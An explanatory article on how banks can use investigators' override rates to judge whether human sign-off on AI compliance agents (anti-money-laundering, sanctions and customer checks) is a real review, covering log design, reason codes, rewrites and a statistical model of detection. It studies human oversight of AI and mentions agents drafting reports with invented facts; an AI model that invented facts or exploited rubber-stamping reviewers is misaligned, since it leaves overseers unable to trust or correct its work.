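# Override rates as evidence that human sign-off on compliance agents is substantive

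## How investigators sign off an agent's recommendation

In banking compliance, an override rate is the share of an AI agent's recommendations that human investigators reject. Banks use these agents to review possible money laundering, matches against sanctions lists and checks on customers. In many banks, an investigator must approve a recommendation before it takes effect, and a bank that wants to show that this approval involves a real review often cites its override rate. The strength of that evidence depends first on what the investigator is approving and how the work reaches them.

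The law requires banks to monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones. Monitoring software raises an alert, a case for review, when activity matches a rule or scores above a threshold. Each review step ends with a decision called a disposition, which for a new alert is usually to close it or escalate it to a fuller investigation. A person used to do all the reading behind this decision. Now an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can fetch records from several systems and work through a procedure, does much of the reading and recommends a disposition with reasons. The investigator's recorded decision to accept or reject this recommendation is the sign-off. A sign-off that replaces the recommended disposition with a different one is an override.

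### One alert, from flag to report

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a larger sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report is an offence called structuring. A typical case might begin with a restaurant making eleven cash deposits in four weeks, each between $8,900 and $9,800. The deposits trigger the bank's structuring rule, and the alert joins a queue. An agent may decide the order of that queue. In the workflow that the software vendor NICE Actimize describes for fraud cases, which go through much the same stages, an agent ranks alerts by risk, urgency and exposure instead of age.

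The agent then gathers evidence. EY's outline of an agent-assisted money-laundering case starts with a summary of the customer's background and earlier alerts, moves on to the transactions, where the investigator can question the agent in a chat window, and ends with the written narrative and the reporting. EY estimates that this saves more than two hours of labour per case. Suppose the agent finds that the restaurant declared heavy cash takings when it opened the account, that its deposits cluster after weekends, and that an investigator closed a similar alert a year ago. The agent recommends closing this alert too and writes a paragraph explaining why.

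The investigator sees a screen that already shows the agent's recommendation. Sardine's *The Agentic Oversight Framework*, one of the fuller vendor accounts of this step, describes an agent that supplies a short rationale, links to the data it used and a summary of the steps it followed. The investigator can accept the recommendation, reject it or look further, and the audit trail records who decided, what they chose, when, and any comments.

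The investigator can read the paragraph, find it plausible and accept the recommendation. Or they can open the links and notice that the restaurant's card takings fell to almost nothing in the same four weeks, which the agent did not weigh. A restaurant with hardly any card customers and about $100,000 in cash needs explaining, so the investigator overrides the recommendation and escalates.

Escalation opens a case. Another investigator, often a more senior one, reviews linked accounts and past activity, and the bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the authorities. In the United States, banks send SARs to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts behind them. The main part of a SAR is a narrative of who did what and why it looks suspicious. Agents also write these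 narratives. Howell (2026), in slides on AI in anti-money-laundering work, describes tools that prepare whole narratives or at least first drafts. In NICE Actimize's *A Step by Step Look at How Agentic AI Transforms Fraud Investigations* (2026), the agent also fills in the form's fields before the investigator gives final approval.

A single alert can lead to separate sign-offs on the alert itself, the decision to file and the text of the report. An investigator may question the alert closely but approve the report's text with little scrutiny.

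For a sanctions alert, the investigator has the narrower task of deciding whether the customer, or the other party to the payment, is the person on the list. The evidence is mostly names, birth dates and addresses. In Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Ushering in a New Era for Sanctions Compliance* (2025), the agent marks each alert "Acknowledge" or "Review", summarizes the evidence and fills in the documentation in advance. Even so, the work is not always quick. Sardine mentions testing with a common name that produces more than 60 hits for politically exposed persons (holders of public office and people close to them) and one sanctions hit, which an article then shows is for someone who has died.

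In customer checks at account opening, the agent may recommend approving the applicant, declining them, or asking for more information. Sardine's agent handles cases where the details an applicant entered do not match the records and the bank has asked for an identity document and a selfie. Banks give riskier customers a longer review, called enhanced due diligence, in which the agent compiles the file and the investigator judges whether the customer's activity makes sense.

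### Why the truth about a closed alert stays unknown

Most alerts are false positives. Sardine says banks close over 95% of system-generated alerts as false positives, and PYMNTS's *Revolut’s AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime* repeats a trade-press figure of up to 95% for traditional systems. Vendors that sell tools to reduce false positives have a reason to favor high figures, but the general picture is not in dispute. Laundering is rare among ordinary payments, while the patterns that rules flag (round sums, sudden transfers abroad, a lot of cash) are common among honest customers. Name matching produces more false positives, which Chartis Research's *The third era of alert adjudication*, written jointly with the vendor Silent Eight, blames on older algorithms that could not cope with multiple datasets and languages. Banks also deliberately set their systems to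 flag broadly, since missing a sanctioned person is far worse than spending an hour on an innocent one.

In these statistics, however, "false positive" generally means an alert that somebody closed, not one later found to be innocent. In most cases nobody finds out whether the customer was innocent, because closing the alert ends the inquiry. A launderer will not report the bank's mistake, and there is usually no victim watching the account, as there is in card fraud, where the cardholder notices the missing money and complains. The bank sees only its own part of a chain of transfers that may run through several other institutions. Even when it files a report, it may never hear what outside investigators concluded. A subpoena, an arrest in the news or a later alert on the same customer sometimes reopens the question, but only for a small and unrepresentative share of closures.

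Sanctions matches are somewhat better in this respect, since a birth date or passport number can settle who someone is. In customer checks, complaints may well alert the bank to honest applicants it turned away, but not to dishonest ones it let in.

Banks fill part of the gap with quality assurance (QA), a second check of a sample of completed reviews. QA staff reopen the file and check whether the investigator followed the procedure, documented the reasons and reached a disposition that the evidence supports. This catches sloppy work but cannot supply facts missing from the file, because QA staff see the same bank records as the investigator. If the restaurant's card takings are not in the file, a QA reviewer who relies only on the file will miss them too.

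### Alerts that nobody signs

Not every alert reaches a person. Chartis Research describes an earlier generation of scoring tools that suppressed alerts below a set risk level, sometimes including real hits. Agents can now do something similar with more reasoning. In June Nasdaq Verafin (2026) announced what it calls auto-dispositioning, in which the agent closes false positives by itself and passes on only the alerts that need a human. Each bank chooses how much automation and human review to apply to each workflow.

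Sardine recommends introducing an agent in stages. A bank starts in "copilot" mode, where the agent prepares a recommendation and a person makes every decision. Once the staff trust the agent, the bank may let it decide some lower-risk alerts alone, with an investigator checking a sample of those decisions afterwards.

Only alerts a person must sign can produce an override. If an agent closes the restaurant alert alone and a sampled check later finds the mistake, the bank records a QA finding, but the override rate does not change. If nobody samples that alert, the bank has no record of the mistake. The override rate can therefore exclude most of what a bank's agent does, and it excludes more as the bank automates more.

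Banks have a commercial incentive to automate more. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* puts the productivity gains from tools that only support investigators at 15 to 20 percent, and argues that such tools often bring no bottom-line benefit at scale. By that reasoning, savings come from removing steps that people perform, and sign-off is one such step.

Vendors can describe an alert as resolved by an agent even when a person made the final decision. Sardine reports that its agents "resolved" more than 98% of customer-check cases and about 55% of more complex work such as sanctions screening, with the rest going to human reviewers. But in its sanctions case study, a person also made the final decision on the 55%. A reader who saw only the headline figure could easily assume that no human had handled those alerts.

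### What three deployments disclose about the human's part

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), which has $34.6 billion in assets, uses two Nasdaq Verafin agents, one for sanctions alerts and one for enhanced due diligence. Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* reports that the bank cut the time it spends on both by 50%. The bank told American Banker much the same, and Crosman's *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (2026) reports there that agents halve the time needed to research alerts.

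There is less information about the investigators. Nasdaq Verafin describes the due diligence agent's output as recommendations for human review, but its *Agentic EDD Analyst* (2026) also says the agent will recommend human follow-up for only the most relevant cases. It is unclear whether anyone signs off the others. In Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce*, David Dawson, the bank's compliance officer for money laundering, says that in the bank's QA, the agents identified 100% of the cases that required further review. This is a strong claim about the agents if the sample was large, but it would be just as true if the investigators had accepted every recommendation unread.

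FIS, which supplies core banking systems, describes a more cautious approach. In May FIS (2026) announced a financial-crimes agent built with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and named BMO and Amalgamated Bank among the first to deploy it. The agent assembles the evidence when a case opens, compares the activity with known laundering patterns and prioritizes the riskiest cases, while investigators "remain in control of every decision". By 16 October the product was on sale as the AML Investigations Agent, and US banks that are not FIS clients can also buy it, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026).

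In its May announcement, FIS describes evidence, pattern checks and ranking, but no proposed disposition. If the agent proposes none, investigators have nothing to override, however carefully they work. FIS also said it would judge the agent by cost per case, low-value manual work and review time. Cost and review time would also fall if investigators stopped checking what the agent gave them.

PYMNTS reports that at Revolut, the London-based financial technology company, AI handles the high-volume, less complex screening and human investigators now work only on higher-risk cases. The company's US chief executive, Cetin Duransoy, claims that its monitoring systems perform "statistically significantly better than human reviews of the transactions". Duransoy may be right, but humans have no part in routine alerts under this arrangement, so any override rate would cover only the higher-risk cases.

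### What a signature leaves out

In another version of the restaurant case, the card takings are normal and the agent is right to recommend closing. One investigator opens the account history, compares the deposits with last year's, checks the card receipts and accepts. Another reads the first line of the summary and accepts. Both leave the same log entry, with a name, a time and the word "accepted". The time each spent might help tell them apart, but not reliably. Sardine reports that agent support cut the human part of some sanctions reviews from between 5 and 20 minutes to about 30 seconds. That is long enough to see that two birth dates on one screen are twenty years apart, but hardly long enough to open the source documents and check whether the agent copied the dates correctly.

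Sardine reports its agent's accuracy at one client, where compliance officers double-checked every approval and decline the agent recommended for new customers. The officers agreed with 100% of the approvals and 90% of the declines, and Sardine concludes from the first number that its agent let in no bad actors. That follows only if the officers would have recognised a bad actor and stopped the approval, because officers who approved everything by reflex would also have agreed with 100% of the approvals. The reversed declines suggest that somebody was reading those files, but there is no similar evidence for the approvals, where a mistake does the most damage.

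Deloitte warns of this outcome, listing rubber-stamping and over-delegated judgment among the risks of agents in banking, especially in high-volume workflows. It doesn't help a bank much if the reflex was usually correct. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Sanctions Screening* says that even a right decision needs a process the bank can explain and defend, and some laws go further and require meaningful human intervention. Banks therefore look for evidence that the examination took place.

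Sign-off is substantive when the investigator examines the case and would reject the recommendation if they found it wrong. This excludes an investigator who studies every file but never dares to contradict the agent, as well as one who rejects every twentieth recommendation without reading it. The record of a correct recommendation cannot show whether the investigator would have rejected a wrong one. Evidence of that has to come from cases where the agent and the investigator could disagree, and overrides are the disagreements that a bank already has on file.

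## What the log records and how the rate is calculated

A disagreement affects the override rate only if the bank's log records it as an override. Two teams of investigators could work identically and one could still have an override rate several times the other's if one bank's log keeps every step of a review and the other's keeps only the last step.

### A log entry, field by field

The table fills in an entry for the restaurant alert, in the version where the investigator notices the collapse in card takings and escalates.

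| Field | Example entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Case and alert type | Alert 20417, structuring | Whether overrides cluster in one kind of alert |
| Agent version | Release 3.2, with the bank's March instructions | Whether a change in the rate began with an update |
| Recommendation and confidence | Close, 91% | What the investigator changed, and whether investigators override only when the agent is unsure |
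| Evidence shown and opened | Shown: profile, deposits, card receipts, last year's alert. Opened: deposits, card receipts | Whether the investigator looked at the records that matter |
| Time of display and decision | 10:02:10 and 10:11:45 | Whether there was time to read anything |
| Investigator | ID 0388 | Whether a few people account for most overrides |
| Final disposition | Escalate | Whether it differs from the recommendation, and in which direction |
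| Reason code | Agent did not weigh evidence on file | Which of the agent's faults recur |
| Free text | "Card takings near zero for the same four weeks" | Whether the code fits the case |
| Later QA result | Escalation supported, 14 May | Whether a second reader of the file agreed |

Legal record-keeping rules may require much less. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, checks logs for a system identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and risk flags. The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they may not cover a bank's compliance agent. Even a bank that met them in full might not be able to tell what the investigator looked at or why they disagreed with the agent. The Act's six-month minimum retention period is also short for money laundering, because the alert that exposes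 a bad closure may come a year or more later.

The version field should record the model, instructions and data sources as well as the vendor's release number, because a change to any of them can change how often the agent is wrong. Suppose the override rate falls from 3% to 1% in a month when the bank updated its agent. The agent may have improved, or the team may have become less attentive. A reader can't tell which without the version field, which shows whether the fall began on the day of the update.

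The log needs separate entries for the evidence the agent showed the investigator and the evidence the investigator opened. If the agent never retrieved the card receipts, an investigator who missed the problem had little chance of seeing it. If the receipts were available and the investigator didn't open them, the review was cursory. Even an opened document may go unread. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a standard format for recording joint work by people and agents, and they concede that the format cannot defend against a person who approves without reading. Their override record does include a content hash, a short code computed from a document, which stops matching if anyone alters the document. A bank's QA staff could use it to check whether the file they reopen in May is the one the investigator saw in March.

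The two times are better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. A reviewer can't do any real reading in three seconds, but one who takes nine minutes may have spent some of that time on a phone call.

### Recording the investigator's view first

The log marks a recommendation to close an alert as "accepted" whether the investigator had already decided to close it, was persuaded by the agent's reasons, or wanted to escalate but gave way. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the investigator's own view from before the recommendation appeared.

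An experiment in medicine shows the value of recording a reviewer's own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates in view. The AI improved their results overall, but experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. From the final estimates alone, the researchers could have seen that an expert and the AI were both wrong, but not that the expert had been right before. The advice may not have caused all of those switches, since people who judge the same image twice do not always give the same answer.

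*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and argues that the human and the AI should each decide independently, with another person breaking the tie when they differ. It says that people shown the AI's advice first are not good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect, and ignore good advice too often. Having them decide independently would also record every disagreement in the log, whoever turns out to be right.

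To form a fully independent first view, investigators have to do much of the reading that the agent took over. *Mandatory Review Workflow*, an undated guide to human oversight under the AI Act, suggests showing the case data before the recommendation, which takes less time. The investigator could click a provisional disposition before seeing the agent's. But in alert review the agent has usually chosen and summarized the data, so if it left out the card takings, the investigator's first view has the same gap. A bank can reasonably ask for the provisional click on most alerts and keep the full version, with the original records and no agent summary, for a sample.

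### Reason codes

Banks have recorded overrides of automated recommendations in consumer lending for decades. A credit-scoring model gives each applicant a number, the bank sets a cut-off, and loan officers sometimes approve an applicant below it or decline one above it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, sorted the reasons for overrides into policy, information and intuition in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). It wanted banks to track overrides by reason and measure how each type performed. The OCC withdrew that guidance in April, and its replacement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), does not cover generative or agentic AI. The categories no longer have official force, but they apply fairly well to compliance agents.

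A policy override might occur because the bank escalates every alert on a politically exposed person, whatever the agent recommends. It shows that the investigator applied a rule, but it is weak evidence of how closely they read the file. An informational override is based on information the agent did not have, such as a branch manager's report that a customer's restaurant has been shut for repairs. Several of these in a row suggest that the agent needs another data source. Intuitive overrides, which the OCC described as "gut feeling", are the hardest to assess afterwards, though an experienced investigator's hunch may be useful.

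Agents need at least one more group of override reasons, for errors in the agent's work. A credit score is calculated from a fixed set of inputs, but an agent reads documents and draws conclusions from them, so it can copy a birth date wrongly, overlook a record it was given or reach a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Overrides for these errors are the most useful for judging whether investigators check the agent's work, because somebody had to compare the recommendation with the file to find the error.

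*Model Management Best Practices*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, advises lenders to give every override a code and to get rid of vague ones such as "general" or "miscellaneous". Without such rules, most of a log can be uninformative, as hospital records show. When prescribing software warns a doctor about a drug, the doctor can override the warning and give a reason. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million such overrides at two Saudi hospitals. The most common reason, at 43%, was "physician approved override", which only restates that an override took place. Doctors selected no reason for another 38%. Fewer than 0.5% had any free text, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

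The override reason "other" can also be misleading. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction warnings in primary care, clinicians chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides but wrote an explanation for only 18 of those 98.

A good reason code names something that a second person can look up. A QA reviewer can check "card receipts do not fit cash deposits" against two records, but "investigator judgement" gives them nothing to check. The list of codes has to be short enough to use under time pressure, with free text for the details. Asking for a brief reason when the investigator accepts also helps, because accepting is easier than rejecting if only rejections need an explanation.

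### Disagreement that never becomes an override

A form with only accept and reject buttons doesn't capture all the ways people disagree with a recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes an air-traffic controller who can accept or override an AI recommendation, but can also modify it, check with a pilot or supervisor, temporarily switch off some of the AI's functions, or pass the problem to technical support. Investigators have close equivalents to most of these options, and many are not recorded as overrides.

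Suppose the investigator on the restaurant case types into the chat window, "What about the card takings?" The agent looks again and changes its recommendation from close to escalate, which the investigator accepts. The investigator has caught a mistake, which is the purpose of sign-off, but a log that keeps only the latest recommendation shows perfect agreement. The log should instead number and keep every recommendation on each case, along with the messages in between.

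Conversations with colleagues are harder to capture. An investigator may change their mind in either direction after talking to one, but the log will show only one person's name against the decision. A "consulted" box for the colleague's name would help, if people filled it in.

Investigators can also pass a case to a supervisor without rejecting the agent's recommendation. If the supervisor then changes the disposition, the bank has to decide whether to count that as an override and whether to attribute it to the investigator or the supervisor. Shahid and colleagues point out that many systems record a person's decision to abstain in the same way as a timeout, so cases that someone deliberately left undecided can't be distinguished from cases that nobody got to.

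Postponement causes the opposite problem, because a log can count it as disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients. Clinicians overrode 742 of them and deferred 182 to the next visit. But in 650 of the overrides, the clinician's reason was that they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, so they were postponing a decision on the advice rather than rejecting it.

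Banks are most likely to lose track of disagreement when the investigator accepts the agent's disposition but rewrites its narrative because it is wrong or badly argued. These corrections can be serious. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), who built a system of agents that drafts suspicious activity reports, warn that language models invent facts and have a limited grasp of crime patterns. Shahid and colleagues propose storing the agent's original and the exact changes, with a flag for whether the edit kept the agent's intent. Many edits that keep the intent suggest that the agent decides well but writes badly, while many that change it suggest faulty judgment.

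Storing only the final text has already caused problems in policing. Draft One, made by the US company Axon, writes police reports from body-camera audio. An investigation by EFF, a US digital-rights group, found that the software discarded its first draft once the officer closed the window. Nobody could tell afterwards whether officers were correcting the drafts or rubber-stamping them, or whether a false statement came from the officer or the machine. California then passed a law that has required police to preserve AI drafts since January 2026 (Vince, 2025, *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines*).

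Axon's *Draft One User Guide* now describes an option to keep the original draft. The option is off by default, and it does not save the versions between the original and the final text. Keeping both texts would be a large improvement for a bank, but if an investigator and a supervisor both edit a report, the two texts do not show who made the correction.

A bank that counts rewrites also has to decide which ones are material. Axon lets police forces require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of a draft's words, and moved words count as changed, so rearranging paragraphs counts as a much larger change than correcting a wrong name. A better test for a bank is whether the edit changes a fact, an amount, a date, a person or the stated grounds for the disposition. To apply this test, someone has to read at least a sample of the edits.

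### One month's work, four rates

Suppose investigators review 10,000 recommendations in a month. They reverse 150. They return another 250 to the agent and accept what comes back. In another 600 cases, they accept the disposition but materially rewrite the narrative. The agent closes 6,000 more alerts without human review.

| What the bank counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 150 ÷ 10,000 | 1.5% |
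| Reversals and returns | 400 ÷ 10,000 | 4% |
| Reversals, returns and rewrites | 1,000 ÷ 10,000 | 10% |
| Reversals, with unreviewed alerts in the denominator | 150 ÷ 16,000 | 0.94% |

All four figures describe the same people doing the same work, but the highest is more than ten times the lowest. The strict override rate, R, is 1.5%, because only the 150 reversals are overrides and only reviewed recommendations belong in the denominator.

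The 0.94% rate is hard to defend as a measure of review because it includes 6,000 unreviewed closures that nobody had the chance to disagree with. It would also drop to 0.5% if the bank let the agent close 20,000 alerts alone next month, even if the investigators did exactly what they did before.

The 4% deserves more attention, but it combines returns that led the agent to change its disposition with returns that only led it to explain the same disposition better. If the agent changed its disposition in 200 of the 250 returned cases, investigators altered the outcome of 350 cases, counting the 150 overrides. That is 3.5%, more than double R. Some systems also log each resubmission as a new recommendation, so investigators' questions increase the denominator to at least 10,250 and lower R to 1.46% or less.

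The 600 rewrites in the 10% figure are decent evidence that investigators read the narratives, but weaker evidence that anyone questioned the dispositions. The denominator of 10,000 is right only if every recommendation came with a narrative. A bank that counts rewritten SARs should divide by the number of SARs the agent drafted, which is far smaller.

An override rate can also leave out hard cases. Some lenders used a band of scores instead of a single cut-off, sent applicants inside the band to an analyst, and excluded them from the override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and wanted lenders to measure overrides against the top of the band. A bank does something similar if it excludes alerts on which the agent had low confidence, where human judgment probably matters most.

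No single definition of the override rate suits every purpose, so a bank does best to publish the underlying counts. A reader can calculate any of these rates from the counts 150, 250, 600, 10,000 and 6,000.

### Upward and downward overrides

An override is upward when the investigator escalates a case that the agent would close, and downward when the investigator closes a case that the agent would escalate. Wrongly closing a case is usually a more serious mistake than wrongly escalating one, so it matters which kind of recommendation investigators are rejecting.

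Credit regulators made a similar distinction between high-side overrides, which decline applicants who scored above the cut-off, and low-side overrides, which approve applicants who scored below it. The OCC calculated the high-side rate as a share of the applicants above the cut-off and the low-side rate as a share of those below. For an agent, the upward rate is upward overrides divided by recommendations to close, and the downward rate is downward overrides divided by recommendations to escalate.

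Two hypothetical banks each match the example above, with 10,000 reviewed recommendations and 150 overrides. At both, the agent recommends closing 9,000 alerts and escalating 1,000.

| | Upward overrides | Upward rate | Downward overrides | Downward rate | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 30 of 9,000 | 0.33% | 120 of 1,000 | 12% | 1.5% |
| Bank B | 135 of 9,000 | 1.5% | 15 of 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

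The combined rate is the same, but most overrides at Bank A reverse the agent's escalations, and investigators hardly ever reopen a case it closed. That could be appropriate if the agent is cautious and escalates too much. It could also mean that investigators approve closures without reading them and look closely only at the cases that would create more work. The pattern was more extreme at Sardine's client, where officers reversed only declines.

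Many alerts have more than two possible outcomes. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes three: the activity has an innocent explanation (close), it needs continued monitoring (monitor), or it should go to a fuller investigation (escalate). A change from close to monitor is upward, and a change from escalate to monitor is downward. Both are smaller than a change between close and escalate, so a bank should count them separately.

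Combining alert types can obscure as much as combining the two directions of override. At the Saudi hospitals, doctors overrode 95% of all warnings but 49% of those about newly recorded drug allergies. Four-fifths of all warnings were about duplicate drugs. In a bank, a large volume of easy name matches could similarly obscure the override rate for structuring alerts, so the rate for each direction needs to be split by alert type.

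A bank can also learn more later about overrides in one direction than in the other. A lender that approves someone below the cut-off finds out whether they repay, but not whether the people it declines would have repaid, so FICO suggests approving a small portion of the high-side cases to find out. In alert review, an upward override sends the case to another investigator, who may confirm or dismiss the suspicion. A downward override ends the inquiry, and the investigator's reason code may be the last entry in the record unless QA staff sample the case.

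## What an override rate can show about the quality of review

An override rate depends on how often the agent is wrong as well as on how well people check it, so a reader can't judge the quality of review from the rate alone. Even if a bank has settled how it counts overrides, a reported rate of 2.3% could mean that its investigators catch nine in ten of the agent's mistakes, or two in ten.

### Where overrides come from

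An override can reverse a wrong recommendation or a correct one, and three quantities determine how many of each a bank will see. The agent error rate, e, is the share of reviewed recommendations that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong recommendations that investigators override. The false-override rate, f, is the share of correct recommendations that they override.

When judging the quality of review, it makes most sense to call an agent's recommendation wrong if a careful investigator with full access to the bank's records would reject it. An agent may recommend closing an alert on a customer who is laundering money when nothing in those records points to laundering, and nobody could fairly blame an investigator for accepting that recommendation.

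Wrong recommendations make up a share e of the total, and investigators override a share d of them, so they add e × d to the override rate. Correct recommendations make up the rest, 1 − e, and add (1 − e) × f. The override rate is the sum:

R = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Epidemiologists use the same formula for disease testing, where the share of people who test positive depends on how common the disease is, how often the test catches it and how often it flags healthy people (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). In alert review, the agent's errors correspond to the disease and the investigator to the test. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) points out that the formula has three unknowns, but the test results supply only one piece of information. A bank that knows only R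 has the same problem.

Splitting the override rate by alert type does not solve this problem. Each type adds one observed rate but also at least one unknown, because the agent will be better at some types than others. Even if investigators were equally good at all of them, ten alert types would give a bank ten rates and twelve unknowns. The missing information has to come from outside the override log, such as from a review by someone who has not seen the agent's recommendation.

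### The same rate with forty times as many missed errors

Two hypothetical banks, C and D, each review 10,000 recommendations in a month.

| | Bank C | Bank D |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error rate (e) | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate (d) | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 180 | 200 |
| **Wrong recommendations accepted** | **20** | **800** |
| False-override rate (f) | 0.5% | 0.3% |
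| Correct recommendations overridden | 49 | 27 |
| Total overrides | 229 | 227 |
| Override rate (R) | 2.29% | 2.27% |
| Override precision | 79% | 88% |

The override rates differ by two cases in 10,000, far less than they would vary by chance from one month to the next. But Bank D signs off 800 wrong recommendations and Bank C signs off 20. Bank D's investigators receive five times as many wrong recommendations, so they can miss most of them and still override as many.

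The last row of the table is override precision, the share of overrides in which the agent was wrong. A second person can check 229 overridden files much faster than 10,000 reviewed ones, but using override precision to judge the quality of review would make the wrong bank look better here. The 800 missed errors at Bank D are all among the accepted recommendations, which a check of overrides does not cover.

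Precision also depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong. If Bank C's investigators kept the same detection and false-override rates, their precision would be about 95% with an agent that was wrong 10% of the time, and just under half with one that was wrong 0.5% of the time. Lewis and Torgerson describe the same effect in testing cattle for bovine tuberculosis on a farm in north-east England, where the disease is rare. The blood test detects about 91% of infected animals and wrongly flags 3.5% of healthy ones, but in a herd where about 1% of animals are infected, four out of five positive results would be false.

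So low precision may only mean that the agent makes few errors for reviewers to find. False overrides still do harm, especially when they close a case the agent was right to escalate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes the risks that people add by intervening, as well as those they remove, in its description of the most demanding form of oversight.

Other signs of diligence don't reliably show the quality of review either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people supervising an AI agent as it wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success in finding defects varied a lot. Similarly, if the card receipts were in a fifth document, an investigator could open only four and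 still feel sure of the answer.

### What a known error rate rules out

The override rate becomes more useful once a bank has an independent measurement of e. Investigators can't catch more errors than they make overrides, so e·d can't be larger than R. Dividing both by e gives a ceiling on the detection rate:

d ≤ R/e

If the agent is wrong 5% of the time and investigators override 1% of its recommendations, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. In 10,000 reviews, there would be 500 errors and 100 overrides, so even if every override were justified, 400 errors would get through. Some overrides are usually mistaken, which makes the true detection rate lower. With a false-override rate of 0.5%, the detection rate would be about 10%.

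For Bank D, the ceiling is 22.7%, close to the true 20%. This is enough to show that review there is poor, even if nobody has measured f. For Bank C, R/e is more than 100%, so it rules out nothing. A low override rate can therefore prove that investigators miss most errors, but they may still miss most errors when the rate is higher.

An override rate that matches the agent's error rate does not show that investigators are catching the errors. Suppose both rates are 5%. Investigators may have overridden every wrong recommendation and no correct ones, but an investigator who rejects every twentieth recommendation without reading it will also have an override rate of 5%, and will catch only about one error in twenty. This investigator overrides wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate (d = f), so the override rate R stays at 5% however often the agent is wrong. Edwards and colleagues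 note that their estimator fails in the same case, when a test is as likely to flag healthy people as sick people.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write, defend and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. This is right when the operator has handled many cases, but too strong when there are few. If an agent is wrong once in a thousand recommendations, an investigator with 200 reviews has an 82% chance of seeing no errors.

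The ceiling is reliable only if e is measured accurately. A vendor's accuracy figure may come from another bank's alerts, or from tidier test cases. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the accuracy of diagnostic tests similarly varies with the population, and they advise considerable caution with manufacturers' estimates. R and e must also cover the same kinds of mistakes. If the measured error rate includes mistakes in the narrative but R counts only changed dispositions, R/e will make investigators look worse than they are.

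The size of the sample used to estimate e also matters. If a bank finds 15 errors in a random sample of 300 recommendations, it estimates an error rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. A careful reader would use the lower figure. With R at 1%, investigators then catch at most a third of the errors instead of a fifth, which is still very poor.

The calculation is often more informative when applied to only one direction of override. At Bank A in the earlier example, the combined override rate was 1.5%, and investigators reversed 30 of the 9,000 closures the agent recommended. If the agent was wrong 2% of the time in each direction, the combined rate would be consistent with investigators catching up to 75% of its errors. But 180 of the closures it recommended would have been wrong, and investigators would have caught at most 30 of those, or a sixth.

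Solving for d exactly also requires f, and a small mistake in f can change the estimate of d greatly, because correct recommendations usually far outnumber wrong ones. With Bank C's R and e, a false-override rate of 0.5% implies that investigators catch 90% of errors, a rate of 1% implies 66%, and a rate of 1.5% implies 41%.

Edwards and colleagues had this problem with HIV tests. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 5.3% tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arose because the false-positive rate came from a study with only 32 uninfected people. A bank that estimates f from a few dozen cases should expect a similarly imprecise estimate.

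### Ability and readiness to disagree

Investigators can catch more errors by getting better at recognizing them or by disagreeing more often, whether or not there is an error. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, measures these separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it for people who oversee AI. The paper distinguishes sensitivity, or how well someone detects errors, from response bias, or how readily they report one given the same evidence.

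In the theory, each recommendation raises some degree of suspicion in the investigator, who overrides it when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations raise more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because a correct closure can look odd and a wrong one can come with a persuasive explanation. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more errors but also rejects more correct recommendations. Catching more errors without rejecting more correct recommendations requires greater sensitivity, meaning less overlap between the two groups.

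Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas. Applied to overrides, they are:

sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

threshold = −½ × [z(d) + z(f)]

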